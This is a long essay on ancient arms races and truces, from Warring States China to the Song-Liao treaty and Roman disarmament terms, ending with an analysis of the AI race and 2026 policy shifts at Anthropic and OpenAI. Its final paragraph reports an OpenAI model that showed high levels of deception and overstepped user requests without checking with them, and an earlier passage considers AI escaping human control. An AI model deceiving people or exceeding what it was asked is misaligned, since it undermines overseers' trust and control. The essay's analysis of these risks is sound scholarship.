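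The evidence that villages built walls in response to their neighbours' walls is indirect. The dates are too imprecise to show who built first, and a drought that hit every village at once could have led them all to build independently. But building continued after 1400, when the rains had improved. Drought can't explain this later building, so fear of the neighbours becomes more likely.

Arkush gives several reasons why the fighting lasted, including the forts themselves. A Colla fort let people plan an attack from somewhere secure, whereas Jervis thought that a ruler who builds only walls makes himself safer without threatening anyone. Because forts were hard to capture, they also kept any one group from conquering the rest and imposing peace. Groups that demanded revenge for every killing would have prolonged the fighting further.

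Another possible reason is that some people gained from war. The Wanka, who lived further north, told Spanish officials who questioned them that their ancestors had fought mainly over farmland, but also over stored food, women and livestock. They said that war leaders called *sinchis* encouraged wars to strengthen their own position, and took more than their share of land and wives. This isn't straightforward testimony, because Spanish and Inca prejudices influenced much of what the chronicles say about earlier Andean people. But it suggests that leaders could profit from war without money, and Arkush thinks the same may have been true of the Colla.

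### Ten thousand years of weapons

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, looked for a general pattern in the Seshat database, using 373 societies from 35 regions over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society had, from types of metal and armour to animals and fortifications, and combined the results into a single score.

They then tested what predicted a region's score a century later. A cause should come before its effect, so this is a better test than asking which things occur together, though it can't rule out a cause they didn't measure. The region's existing technology was by far the strongest predictor. The table shows the other predictors in their best model, with effects in standard deviations.

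| Measured a century earlier | Effect on military technology |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Military technology of regions with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Crop yields | 0.020 |
| Size of the society (population, territory, largest town, levels of hierarchy) | No consistent effect |
| Sophistication (government, infrastructure, information systems, money) | No consistent effect |

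These effects are small over one century but can build up over many. The crop-yield effect is the least certain, since it disappeared in some of the checks.

The last row matters most here. Societies that scored higher on a measure combining money with three other things did not pull ahead in military technology, as they might have if money and markets drove military innovation. Because the measure is combined, it doesn't show the effect of money alone. Turchin and colleagues conclude that a society's technology depended less on its own characteristics than on the networks of information and competition around it. They suggest that iron and cavalry set off arms races.

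This is at most indirect evidence that rivalry is enough, because the study measured distance from the Silk Routes, which were trade routes, rather than rivalry itself. A society near these routes may have armed because it had dangerous neighbours, or because merchants and travellers brought new ideas. General closeness to other regions had no significant effect, which counts somewhat against the theory that neighbours copy each other. Steps of a hundred years are also far too long to show Ptolemy responding to Demetrius, or Qin copying Wei.

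Seshat has been controversial. A 2019 article in *Nature* used it to argue that large societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence about such gods as evidence that there were none, and the journal published a retraction in 2021. The weapons study avoided this mistake by leaving gaps in its technology scores unfilled and running its analysis with many different estimates for other missing values. Better statistics can't resolve another complaint from historians, that research assistants without specialist training made many of the judgements in the database.

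### What was missing and what was not

None of these societies was capitalist, so capitalism can't be necessary for an arms race, as long as rivals in at least one case were responding to one another. The Chinese kingdoms meet that condition best.

It is harder to show that arms races can happen without markets. The best evidence that rivals armed in response to each other comes from China and the Mediterranean, where people used coins. The Māori and the Colla had no money, but nobody can show that they built a particular fort in response to another. They probably built some that way, since they put so many close together and kept strengthening them for so long, but this is an inference.

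The desire for gain was present in every case. Qin's soldiers wanted land, the Silver Shields wanted their loot and the *sinchis* wanted wives and fields. Gat, who traced the first wars to scarcity, would expect this. None of these cases therefore refutes a version of the profit view broad enough to count any wish for more as profit.

But that version explains very little, because a constant desire can't account for a change in behavior. The Colla presumably wanted good land as much in 1100 as in 1350, yet they built few forts at the earlier date and many by the later one. The most likely change in their case was drought, and in China it was the growing ability of governments to tax and conscript their people.

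## Whether rivals could agree to stop

If these arms races were coordination failures, some of the rivals should have noticed. Several did, and tried to stop. Their attempts are better evidence of what rulers wanted than the size of their armies and fleets.

### The covenant of 546 BC

In the sixth century BC, Jin in the north and Chu in the south each led a league of smaller states and fought over the states between them. Xiang Xu, a minister in the state of Song, one of those caught in between, was friendly with the chief ministers of both Jin and Chu, and he proposed that the two leagues stop fighting.

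The main source for what followed is the *Zuozhuan*, a history probably compiled in the fourth century BC by people who knew how events had turned out. In its account, Xiang Xu wanted to make a name for himself. Historion's *Appendix III*, an old English retelling that calls the meeting a "Hague Conference", also gives the arguments at each court. A Jin minister called war ruinous to the people and a waste of wealth. He expected the plan to fail but thought Jin had to accept it, because otherwise Chu would accept first and win over the smaller states. Qi disliked the idea but agreed because it didn't want its own people to blame it for the next war. Qin also agreed, and fourteen states attended.

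Some of Jin's ministers did see war as a loss for all sides, but the fear that Chu would look more peaceful than Jin decided the matter. Because the two states were competing for allies, restraint was, unusually, an advantage.

The parties to a covenant killed an animal, usually a calf, smeared its blood on their lips and buried a copy of the terms with it. The main term in 546 BC was that Jin's followers would also pay court to Chu, and Chu's followers to Jin. Qi and Qin were exempt because they were too strong to be anyone's followers.

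No state gave up any weapons. Chu's delegates came to the ceremony with armour under their clothes, and the two sides argued over which of them should smear the sacrificial blood first until Jin gave way to Chu. Seventeen years later, Jin paraded 4,000 chariots at a meeting of the states.

Xiang Xu asked his duke for a reward and received sixty towns. When he showed the document granting them to Zihan, another minister of Song, Zihan was furious. He said that small states survived because they feared Jin and Chu, and that they would grow arrogant and fall into disorder without that fear. He added that Heaven had produced five materials (metal, wood, water, fire and earth), that people used them all, and that nobody could abolish weapons. Zihan scraped off the writing and threw the document to the ground, and Xiang Xu turned down the towns.

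Zihan was attacking disarmament, but the covenant left every army intact. He still had a point about Song's safety, which depended on Jin and Chu each keeping an army that the other respected.

### Why an earlier covenant failed

Jin and Chu had tried before, in 579 BC, when another minister of Song brought them together. That covenant, whose text is in the Chinese Text Project's *Cheng Gong Shi Er Nian*, was more ambitious than the later one. The two states promised not to attack each other, to help each other in disasters and to fight anyone who harmed the other. They asked the gods to destroy the army of whoever broke the oath.

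Chu broke the covenant within three years. In the *Zuozhuan*, a colleague of the Chu commander objects that they have only just sworn to it, and the commander answers that they should advance when the enemy gives them an opening, regardless of the covenant.

The two great powers were soon fighting over Zheng, one of the small states between them. According to 5000yan's *Battle of Yanling between Jin and Chu*, Zheng relied on Jin's backing to attack an ally of Chu. Chu then offered Zheng land to change sides, and when Zheng accepted, Jin went to war in 575 BC. The covenant of 546 addressed this kind of quarrel, which the oath of 579 had not. A small state that already paid court to both powers had less to gain by deserting one of them, and that power had less to lose.

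This arrangement burdened the small states, which now owed gifts to two courts. In 529 BC Zichan, the chief minister of Zheng, argued with Jin's representatives from noon until dusk to get his state's contribution reduced.

The states renewed the covenant in 541 BC. In the Chinese Text Project's translation of *Zhao Gong*, a Jin officer warns Zhao Wu, Jin's chief minister, that Chu got the better of Jin last time and now has a leader nobody trusts. Zhao Wu answers that he will rely on good faith, like a farmer who keeps weeding through a bad year because a good harvest will come. While the delegates were still meeting, the state of Lu attacked a neighbour. Chu wanted to execute Lu's envoy in response, but Zhao Wu persuaded Chu not to.

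Jin and Chu fought no major war against each other for about forty years after 546 BC, but the historian Yuri Pines still counts the experiment as a failure. In a July 2026 talk for Cambridge's Faculty of Asian and Middle Eastern Studies, he discussed why the statesmen of this period tried orders with one, two and several leading powers, and why none of these orders lasted. According to a review of his *China's Aristocratic Age* in Asian Review of Books, the system was stable only while the leading states kept to vague traditions of self-restraint. Chu soon annexed two of the small states, Chen and Cai, though both regained their independence a few years later.

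Forty years was still a good result by the standards of the time, but it is hard to say how much of it the covenant produced. Jin's great families were occupied with their own rivalries, and Chu had a new enemy to its east, the state of Wu. An adviser from Jin had taught Wu's soldiers to use chariots, and Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC. Jin and Chu might have left each other alone even without the covenant.

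### The Mohists' campaign against attack

No similar agreement followed in the Warring States period, but some people kept arguing for one. The best organised of them were the followers of Mozi, a philosopher of the later fifth century BC.

One essay in the book named after Mozi starts with a man who steals peaches from an orchard, and everyone condemns him. They condemn more strongly a man who steals a dog or a pig, and still more strongly a murderer. But when a ruler attacks a state, the same people praise him and record his deeds for posterity.

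The Mohists also argued that war harms the attacker. A spring campaign ruins the planting, an autumn one ruins the harvest, and few of the weapons, oxen and horses come back. They said states already had more land than their people could farm, so a ruler who spent thousands of lives capturing a walled town was losing people he needed to gain land he didn't. If they were right, war was a mistake even for the winner, and kings only needed to be shown this to give it up.

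Mozi's opponents answered that Chu, Jin and a few other states had started small and grown huge by conquest. He replied that if only four or five of ten thousand patients recovered after taking a medicine, nobody would call it good. That is a sound reason not to recommend war to states in general, but a king who expects his state to be one of the few that succeed can ignore it.

The Mohists also tried to deter attacks by preparing defences. In their best-known story, the engineer Gongshu Ban has built ladders for Chu to use against the walls of Song. Mozi walks for ten days and nights to Chu's capital, where he lays his belt on the floor to represent a city wall. Gongshu Ban attacks it in nine different ways, and Mozi defeats him each time. Gongshu Ban then hints that he knows another way to win. Mozi tells the king that this means killing him, and that it won't help, because 300 of his followers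 are already on the walls of Song with his equipment. The king calls off the attack.

The story appears only in the Mohists' own book, so it may never have happened. But the book has technical chapters on defence against ladders, flooding and tunnels, so their expertise was real. In Jervis's terms, the Mohists were trying to give defence the advantage, which doesn't require a treaty or trust between rivals.

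Mohist doctrine committed its followers to defending whoever was under siege. In 381 BC about 180 of them died with their leader holding a town for a nobleman of Chu, who had fled after taking part in the attack that killed the reformer Wu Qi. In a book compiled for Lü Buwei, the chancellor of Qin, in about 239 BC, scholars objected mainly that people who always rescue the besieged will protect wicked rulers as readily as good ones. The argument was convenient for Lü to publish, though it isn't obviously wrong.

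In the same book, the philosopher Gongsun Long urged the king of Yan to end war, and the king said he would gladly discuss it. Gongsun Long said he didn't believe him. He pointed out that when the king had wanted to destroy Qi, he had supported every scholar who shared that aim and no one else, and that the advisers at his court were still all experts in war. The king had no answer. Even if the scene is invented, its author thought that kings would praise peace while preparing for war.

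### Did the Greeks ban missiles?

Greek writers recorded what looks like an early arms control agreement. In about 700 BC, Chalcis and Eretria, two cities on the island of Euboea, fought over the Lelantine plain, which lay between them. The geographer Strabo, writing some seven centuries later, says they agreed on rules for the fighting, and that a pillar in a sanctuary near Eretria recorded a ban on long-range missiles. Polybius says earlier Greeks agreed not to use hidden or long-range weapons against one another, but he doesn't name a war.

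The poet Archilochus, who lived much closer to the time, wrote that when the lords of Euboea fight on the plain there won't be many bows or slings, because they are masters of the spear and fight with swords. He describes a custom, or perhaps a point of pride, and mentions no agreement.

The historian Everett Wheeler argued in 1987 that someone, probably the historian Ephorus, invented the treaty in the fourth century BC. The catapult was new to Greeks then, and some of them would have liked to believe that their ancestors had outlawed such weapons. The pillar is also suspicious, because the Greek alphabet was still new in 700 BC and no inscribed treaty survives from anywhere near that date.

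I wouldn't treat the ban as evidence that rivals could agree to stop. If it existed, it limited how the two cities fought but didn't stop them from fighting. It would also have suited the rich men on both sides, who could afford armour and had good reason to keep poorer men with slings off the field.

### The Song and the Liao

The strongest evidence that armed rivals can agree to stop is a treaty between the Song and Liao dynasties, made more than a thousand years after Qin's conquest. By AD 1004 the Song ruled most of China, and the Liao, a dynasty of nomadic origin, ruled the lands to its north. They had fought on and off for a quarter of a century. That autumn the Liao invaded, and the Song emperor went north to join his army. The two sides swore peace in January 1005. Many books date the treaty to 1004 because it was still the last month of the Chinese year.

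In *Texts on Song-Liao Political Relations*, Tsao translates the Liao emperor's oath. The Song would deliver 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver (about four tonnes) to a border town every year. Each side would keep its troops on its own land and not hide the other's fugitives. Cities could keep their existing walls and moats, but "any new constructions, including dredging waterways, are prohibited."

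The Liao wanted back some land near the border that one dynasty had given them and a later one had taken. The Song emperor told his envoy, Cao Liyong, not to give up land, but said there was a precedent for giving nomads silk. The Liao emperor's mother received Cao in her carriage and gave him a meal, but he refused to discuss the land. One of her officials protested that going home with only gold and silk would disgrace them.

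A payment could settle the dispute because war was expensive for both sides. Suppose the land is worth 100 to either side, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each of them 30. Fighting is then worth 20 to each (50 − 30). The Liao would rather fight than leave the land to the Song for nothing, so without a payment there is a deadlock. But if the Song keep the land and pay the Liao anything between 20 and 80, both do better than they would by fighting. The three games in the first section left out such payments, which can sometimes remove a deadlock.

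Annual payments also helped to enforce the deal. The Liao would lose the silk and silver if they attacked, and the Song could expect an attack if they stopped paying. One Song chief minister estimated that the payments cost less than a hundredth of what war did. The Song also recovered much of the silver through border trade.

Each court could describe the peace in a way that suited it. The Song emperor agreed to treat the Liao emperor's mother as his aunt, and each ruler recognised the other as a Son of Heaven, which Tsao says had never happened before. In the Song dynasty's official history, the Liao asked for peace after losing more than 100,000 killed and wounded at one city. In the Liao history, the Song approached first, and the entry for that city records only that the Liao attacked and did not win.

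The peace had two serious crises. In 1042, while the Song were at war with another neighbour, the Tangut state of Xi Xia, the Liao massed troops and demanded the land again. They settled for another 100,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver a year. The Song envoy, Fu Bi, told the Liao emperor that in peacetime the payments went to him alone, whereas in a war his officers would collect the profits and he would bear the losses. In the 1070s the two governments disputed part of the border, and settled that by negotiation too.

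The limits on building didn't hold perfectly. In 1042 the Liao complained about a Song belt of ponds and flooded fields that stopped cavalry, and the new oath allowed the existing ponds but no additions. The treaty didn't limit armies. By the Song's official totals, their army grew from 666,000 men in the late 990s to 912,000 in about 1020 and nearly 1.26 million in the 1040s, when they were fighting Xi Xia. The treaty ended the war with the Liao for more than a century, but the Song paid for a huge army throughout.

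Some people at the time thought the payments were a serious mistake. In the eleventh century, the essayist Su Xun wrote that the six states had fallen to Qin because they kept buying it off with land, which he compared to carrying firewood to put out a fire. Readers have usually taken this as an attack on his own government's policy. But the comparison is imperfect, because silk and silver made the Liao court richer without moving the border. Land gave Qin more farmers, more soldiers and a better starting point for its next attack, so each concession made the next demand harder to refuse.

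McKinney (2020), in *Periods of Peace Between Major Powers in World History*, tests a theory of peace between equals on three cases, including the Song and the Liao. He proposes that peace requires both powers to accept that the balance between them is stable, recognise each other fully as equals, and settle their territorial disputes in a way both think legitimate. The treaty of 1005 fits all three conditions, but the first is hard to test because the best sign that two rivals accept a balance is that they have stopped fighting over it.

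The way the peace ended supports him better. The Song kept the treaty for over a century, but they never stopped wanting the northern districts that the Liao held. In the early 1120s the Liao were losing a war against the Jurchen, a people from further north-east. The Liao now looked weak, so the Song abandoned the treaty and joined the attack. The Jurchen destroyed the Liao in 1125 and captured the Song capital two years later.

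### Limits imposed by a victor

Rome also put limits on its rivals' arms, after beating them. The figures below come from Polybius.

| Date (BC) | Defeated power | Warships it could keep | Payment to Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carthage | Ten triremes | 10,000 talents over 50 years |
| 196 | Philip V of Macedonia | Five light vessels and one "sixteen" | 1,000 talents, half at once and half over ten years |
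| 188 | Antiochus III | Ten decked ships | 12,000 talents over 12 years |

The Roman historian Livy mostly agrees, though he says Antiochus's ten ships were light, with no more than 30 oars each. He calls Philip's "sixteen" almost too big to manage, which may be why the Romans let him keep it. He also reports that after the peace of 201 the Roman general Scipio burned Carthage's fleet within sight of the city, and that some writers put the number of ships at 500.

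Carthage and Antiochus had to give up their elephants as well. Carthage could not fight wars outside Africa and needed Rome's permission to fight them within Africa. Antiochus's warships could not sail west of a cape on the south coast of what is now Turkey.

These limits were far stricter than anything Jin and Chu or the Song and the Liao accepted, and they applied to one side only. They lasted as long as Rome enforced them. In about 163 BC the Senate sent Gnaeus Octavius to Syria, where the Seleucids had more warships and elephants than the treaty allowed. He had the ships burned and the elephants crippled, and a man named Leptines murdered him for it. At Carthage, which was allowed ten triremes, archaeologists have excavated a round naval harbour with sheds for well over a hundred warships. Many of them date it to the second century BC. If they are right, Carthage was preparing for a much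 larger fleet than its treaty permitted.

Obedience didn't protect Carthage either. Its neighbour Masinissa, an ally of Rome, kept taking its land, and Rome kept ruling in his favour. Eventually Carthage fought back without Rome's permission. In 149 BC the Romans demanded its weapons, and the Carthaginians handed over armour for 200,000 men and some 2,000 catapults. Then the Romans told them to abandon the city and move inland. They refused, and Rome destroyed the city three years later. A victor can stop an arms race by disarming the loser, but the loser can't hold the victor to the bargain.

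### How rivalries usually ended

In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth studied rival states outside modern Europe. They recruited specialists on eight systems of states, which together covered more than 2,000 years and ranged from the ancient Middle East, Greece, Rome, India and China to the Americas before and after Columbus. Each specialist asked whether states had allied or armed against the strongest state, and whether doing so had worked.

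Hui reports the editors' conclusion that "a mix of anarchy and hierarchy" is universal. One power often dominated, at least for a time: Assyria and later Persia in the Middle East, the Mauryan empire in India, Rome around the Mediterranean and Qin in China. Hui adds classical Greece and the Maya to the systems in which one power came to dominate. According to the editors, the difficulty of governing conquered territory, or the arrival of new states at the edge of the system, usually limited a conqueror.

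Eight cases chosen by interested scholars aren't a random sample, and the result depends on the date at which each outcome is judged. Assyria's empire collapsed within a few decades of its greatest extent. Qin's fell apart about fifteen years after it was complete, and in 205 BC China had rival armies again. It is safer to conclude that these contests commonly end in domination, which often doesn't last.

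### The rivalries nobody wrote about

Any list of ancient rivalries probably contains too many arms races, because rivals who left each other alone fought fewer wars for historians to write about and built fewer forts for archaeologists to find.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that 40 out of 100 pairs of rivals raced, and that enough evidence survives to identify 90 per cent of the pairs that raced but only 20 per cent of those that didn't. We would know of 36 pairs that raced and 12 that didn't, and conclude that 75 per cent of rivals race when the true figure is 40 per cent.

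If Rome and Carthage had never gone to war, we might not know about the two centuries of peace that came first. Polybius looked for their early treaties only because he wanted to know who was to blame for the later wars. He found the texts on bronze tablets in Rome. The oldest, which he dated to about 509 BC, was in Latin so archaic that experts could barely read parts of it. The treaties set out where each side could sail and trade, and the two cities didn't fight a war until 264 BC. But Rome had hardly any navy for most of that time, so this peace was easier to keep than one between equals.

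McKinney points out that scholars of international relations have studied periods of peace as such only for the years since 1815, less than 5 per cent of recorded history. His other two cases are the great powers of the Near East in the late Bronze Age, and Rome and Persia in late antiquity. By his dates, Egypt and its rivals were relatively peaceful from about 1417 to 1350 BC and again from about 1259 to 1177 BC, about 40 per cent of the period he covers. Rome and Persia fought for 150 years and then kept the peace through most of the fifth century AD, with two brief exceptions.

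McKinney looked for examples of peace, so his cases don't show how common it was. But they do show that Song China wasn't an isolated exception, and they weaken the claim that rivals without a common authority always race until one of them wins.

The annals of Lu mention about 140 covenants in roughly 240 years, or one every 21 months, so getting rivals to swear an oath was evidently easy. The covenants we know most about may be the ones that failed, because the annalists had nothing more to write down if an oath held but recorded the war that followed if it was broken.

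### What the lasting truces had in common

The peace of 546 BC and the treaty of 1005 both came after decades of fighting in which neither side could decisively defeat the other. The covenant of 579 BC came at a similar stage and still failed, so stalemate wasn't enough. The two later agreements also dealt with what the rivals were fighting over. Jin and Chu shared their followers, and the Song paid the Liao for land the Song wouldn't give back.

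Each side could also easily see whether the other was complying. It could tell whether a small state's envoys had arrived at court or silk had reached the border town, and anyone could see a new city wall. Neither agreement tried to limit the size of armies, which would have been much harder to check. Each side also kept enough strength to punish a breach, unlike Carthage after 201 BC.

Both truces were between two leading powers, and in both cases a third power caused the trouble. Wu, which had taken no part in the covenant of 546, wrecked one of the two powers that had sworn to it. The Jurchen gave the Song a chance to profit by breaking the other truce. Two rivals have only each other to watch, but the seven main Warring States made up 21 pairs, and a truce between any two would have freed both to attack another state.

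## What the ancient cases can show about AI

Few writers have argued from these ancient rivalries to AI, and the Hellenistic fleets hardly come up. The main exception is Huang's *Welcome To The New Warring States*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. Huang compares the decades after 1945 to the Spring and Autumn period, when states still deferred to a Zhou king who had little power, and compares the United Nations to that king. China and the United States now accuse each other of being Qin, and Huang thinks both may be right. Moon (2026), in *Today's diverging paths of human virtue, hegemony and tyranny*, also uses the comparison in a newspaper column about the world order.

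Huang also calls AI the modern "iron". The parallel is doubtful, because smiths switched from bronze to iron slowly and, as Huang says elsewhere in the essay, Qin's advantage lay mostly in its administration. Following the political scientist John Mearsheimer, Huang argues that Qin's rivals failed to cooperate "because trust cannot be enforced". This is the rivalry view, but Huang also mentions that these states kept seizing cities from one another, which could equally mean that they wanted the land. Huang doesn't ask whether AI companies might be racing for profit.

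### Four claims

Someone who cites the Warring States in an argument about AI could be trying to prove or disprove several different things.

| Claim | What a race before capitalism does to it |
|---|---|
| Races can't happen without the profit motive of capitalist firms | Refutes it, if one case is clear |
| Profit drives the race to build AI | Leaves it as it was |
| Taking the profit out would end the AI race | Makes it less likely |
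| The AI race is a coordination failure | Supports it only if the ancient rivals would have preferred mutual restraint, and AI developers resemble them |

The Chinese kingdoms are a clear enough case to refute the claim that arms races require capitalism, but they can't show what drives AI companies. Capitalism could still be a cause of the AI race even though earlier arms races happened without it.

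The ancient cases can only change our estimate of how likely the AI race would be to continue without profit. They show that governments can sustain an arms race through taxes and conscription. In 2024 an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that the US government set up "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A public programme would still have contractors who wanted it to grow, but it wouldn't need investors who expected a return. It would probably also have less money than the companies have raised, so removing profit might slow the race a good deal without ending it.

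Qin's six neighbours in the Warring States period are an example of coordination failure, but Qin itself is a counterexample because it came to prefer conquest to any peace on offer. Both kinds of contest existed in the same place at the same time, so the case does not help to decide which kind AI is.

### What is different about AI

The seven kings had nobody above them, but American AI companies are subject to a government that can give them all the same order. The contest between the companies therefore isn't anarchy in the sense that Herz and Waltz meant.

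The race between AI companies looks more like Jin before it broke up. Jin had a duke, but its great families fought each other because they had grown too strong for him to control. An authority can stop such a contest only if it is willing and able to act. If the US government could bind the companies but doesn't, its inaction partly explains their race, and lobbying or fear of China may explain the inaction. Only the contest between governments resembles the Warring States in having no higher authority at all.

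The prize is different too. Qin and Han fought over land, which only one of them could hold. The benefits of AI are harder to keep from rivals, since a country can benefit from a medicine that another country's AI discovered. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying would make any lead short-lived. Shared benefits and a short-lived lead would make second place more bearable than it was for Han. But Rendall and colleagues also cite writers who think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. If those writers are right, second place could be as bad as it was for Han, and the loser might have much less warning.

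The biggest difference between AI and ancient weapons is what AI could do to the side that built it. Ancient rulers and generals also had to worry about their own forces. The Silver Shields, for example, handed their general Eumenes over to his enemy Antigonus. But when an army changed sides, the rival gained, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might harm the rival as much as the builder. No ancient king had to consider a weapon like that, so the ancient cases can't show how rulers behave when they do.

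This also undermines the three games in the first section, which all rank "we hold back and they don't" as the worst outcome. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape control will think the worst outcome is that anybody builds it, and won't much care who does.

AI developers may also have less time to learn. Jin and Chu made peace after decades of fighting in which neither could beat the other, and so did the Song and the Liao. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, as some researchers expect, the rivals won't have decades to reach a stalemate and get tired of it.

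### People racing and reasons to race

Grace compares AI developers to cities hauling in wooden horses, and also to champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and anyone who came to win a prize has the wrong strategy.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to excuse going fast despite great harm to everyone else, and to excuse not trying to coordinate with rivals who, they say, will never stop. Neither excuse works unless going fast is also the best choice for the people doing it, and she thinks that with AI this isn't clear even for someone who is entirely selfish.

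The Mohists also argued that war was a mistake even for the attacker, but Qin later gained a great deal from it. Entering a contest can be a mistake for most participants and still be worth the risk for one of them.

That makes it risky to tell a government that racing is against its interests, because it may agree that this is true in general but think itself the exception. But to be the exception in a race to superintelligence, a government would have to keep control of what it built as well as beat its rivals.

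### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when racing stops being the best move. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses is less likely to beat a rival that races, but if it wins, it keeps control.

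A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth less than 1, and 0 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both suffer the same harm, *C*, which can be larger than 1.

Suppose the two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses has about an 82 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. This is below 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so each state then does better to pause if the other does.

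A state needs a much stronger reason to pause if its rival is racing. The table shows the thresholds their formulas give for two equal states.

| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
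| A safe loser gets 30 per cent of the prize, little uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

When *C* is below the first figure in a row, both states race. When it is above the second, both pause even without an agreement, and a state that still races is like one of Grace's chess players. When *C* is between the two figures, the states are in a stag hunt, where each should do whatever it expects the other to do.

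A race between unequal states is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused, and *C* is 2. With the assumptions in the top row, the leader should pause whether its rival races or pauses. But the rival should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

The model cannot represent a state like Qin. In its equations, a joint pause removes the 15 per cent risk and leaves each side's chance of winning the same as in a joint race. Both states therefore always prefer the pause, and deadlock is impossible by assumption. A real state in the lead might expect its rival to catch up during a pause. If that would cut its chance of winning from 90 per cent to 50, and the winner takes everything, it would prefer a joint race as long as *C* is below about 1.8. Its rival would prefer a joint pause, so no simple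 agreement to stop would suit both.

The outcome also depends on what leaders believe *C* to be, since nobody can measure it. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is shifting in favour of a pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic (2026) said the policy climate had since moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. Two of the seven people who wrote the paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a reason to examine the paper's assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the algebra wrong.

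They also treat each country as one rational player, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A president with a four-year term may care more about the next election than about a risk that falls mostly on his successors. A king who kept the conquered land but bore only a fifth of the war's cost had a similar reason to gamble.

### Fear of a rival that may not be racing

Rendall and colleagues argue in prose rather than equations. (Leonard Dung worked on both papers, so they aren't independent.) Rendall's group expects the prospect of superintelligence to create an intense security dilemma, and bases this on both of Jervis's variables. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead. Some analysts also expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike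 back. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, and thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy or the controls on technology that went with the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements don't suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Some of these people may believe it, and some may be exaggerating the threat because it helps their companies. Rendall and colleagues worry that China will start to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

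If they are right, a mistaken fear could still produce a real arms race, much as a mistaken belief in quick victory did before 1914. But fear would also be a poorer explanation of how fast American companies have developed AI, and profit or ambition a better one. Their evidence is mostly public behaviour, though, and a government racing in secret would try to appear not to be racing.

The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200. That weakens the evidence that the government puts security above its companies' sales.

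### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Washington did in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while the others carried on. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before a rival had forced it to.

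In a post published the same day, Anthropic gave more reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety. And some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research organisation, has said that security strong enough to stop the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".

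In the February policy, Anthropic still promised to delay in some cases, but these depended on its competitors. If Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a comparable model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good.

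This is how someone in a stag hunt behaves, holding back if the others do. But the word "every" makes the condition hard to meet. If there were five such competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. The kings who tried to unite against Qin had a similar problem, since each extra ally was another who might not fight.

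Anthropic's stated reasons fit the rivalry view, as does one executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted from Time in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). But a company that cared only about revenue could have said the same things. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company now expect it to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

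The promise about a lead could help separate the two explanations. A company that would slow down if not for its rivals should do so once it is well ahead of them, while one that needs the revenue should keep selling. The test would have to use the version of the policy in force at the time, because Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop alone. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. It cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached a critical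 level of hacking ability. It estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about a fifth.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

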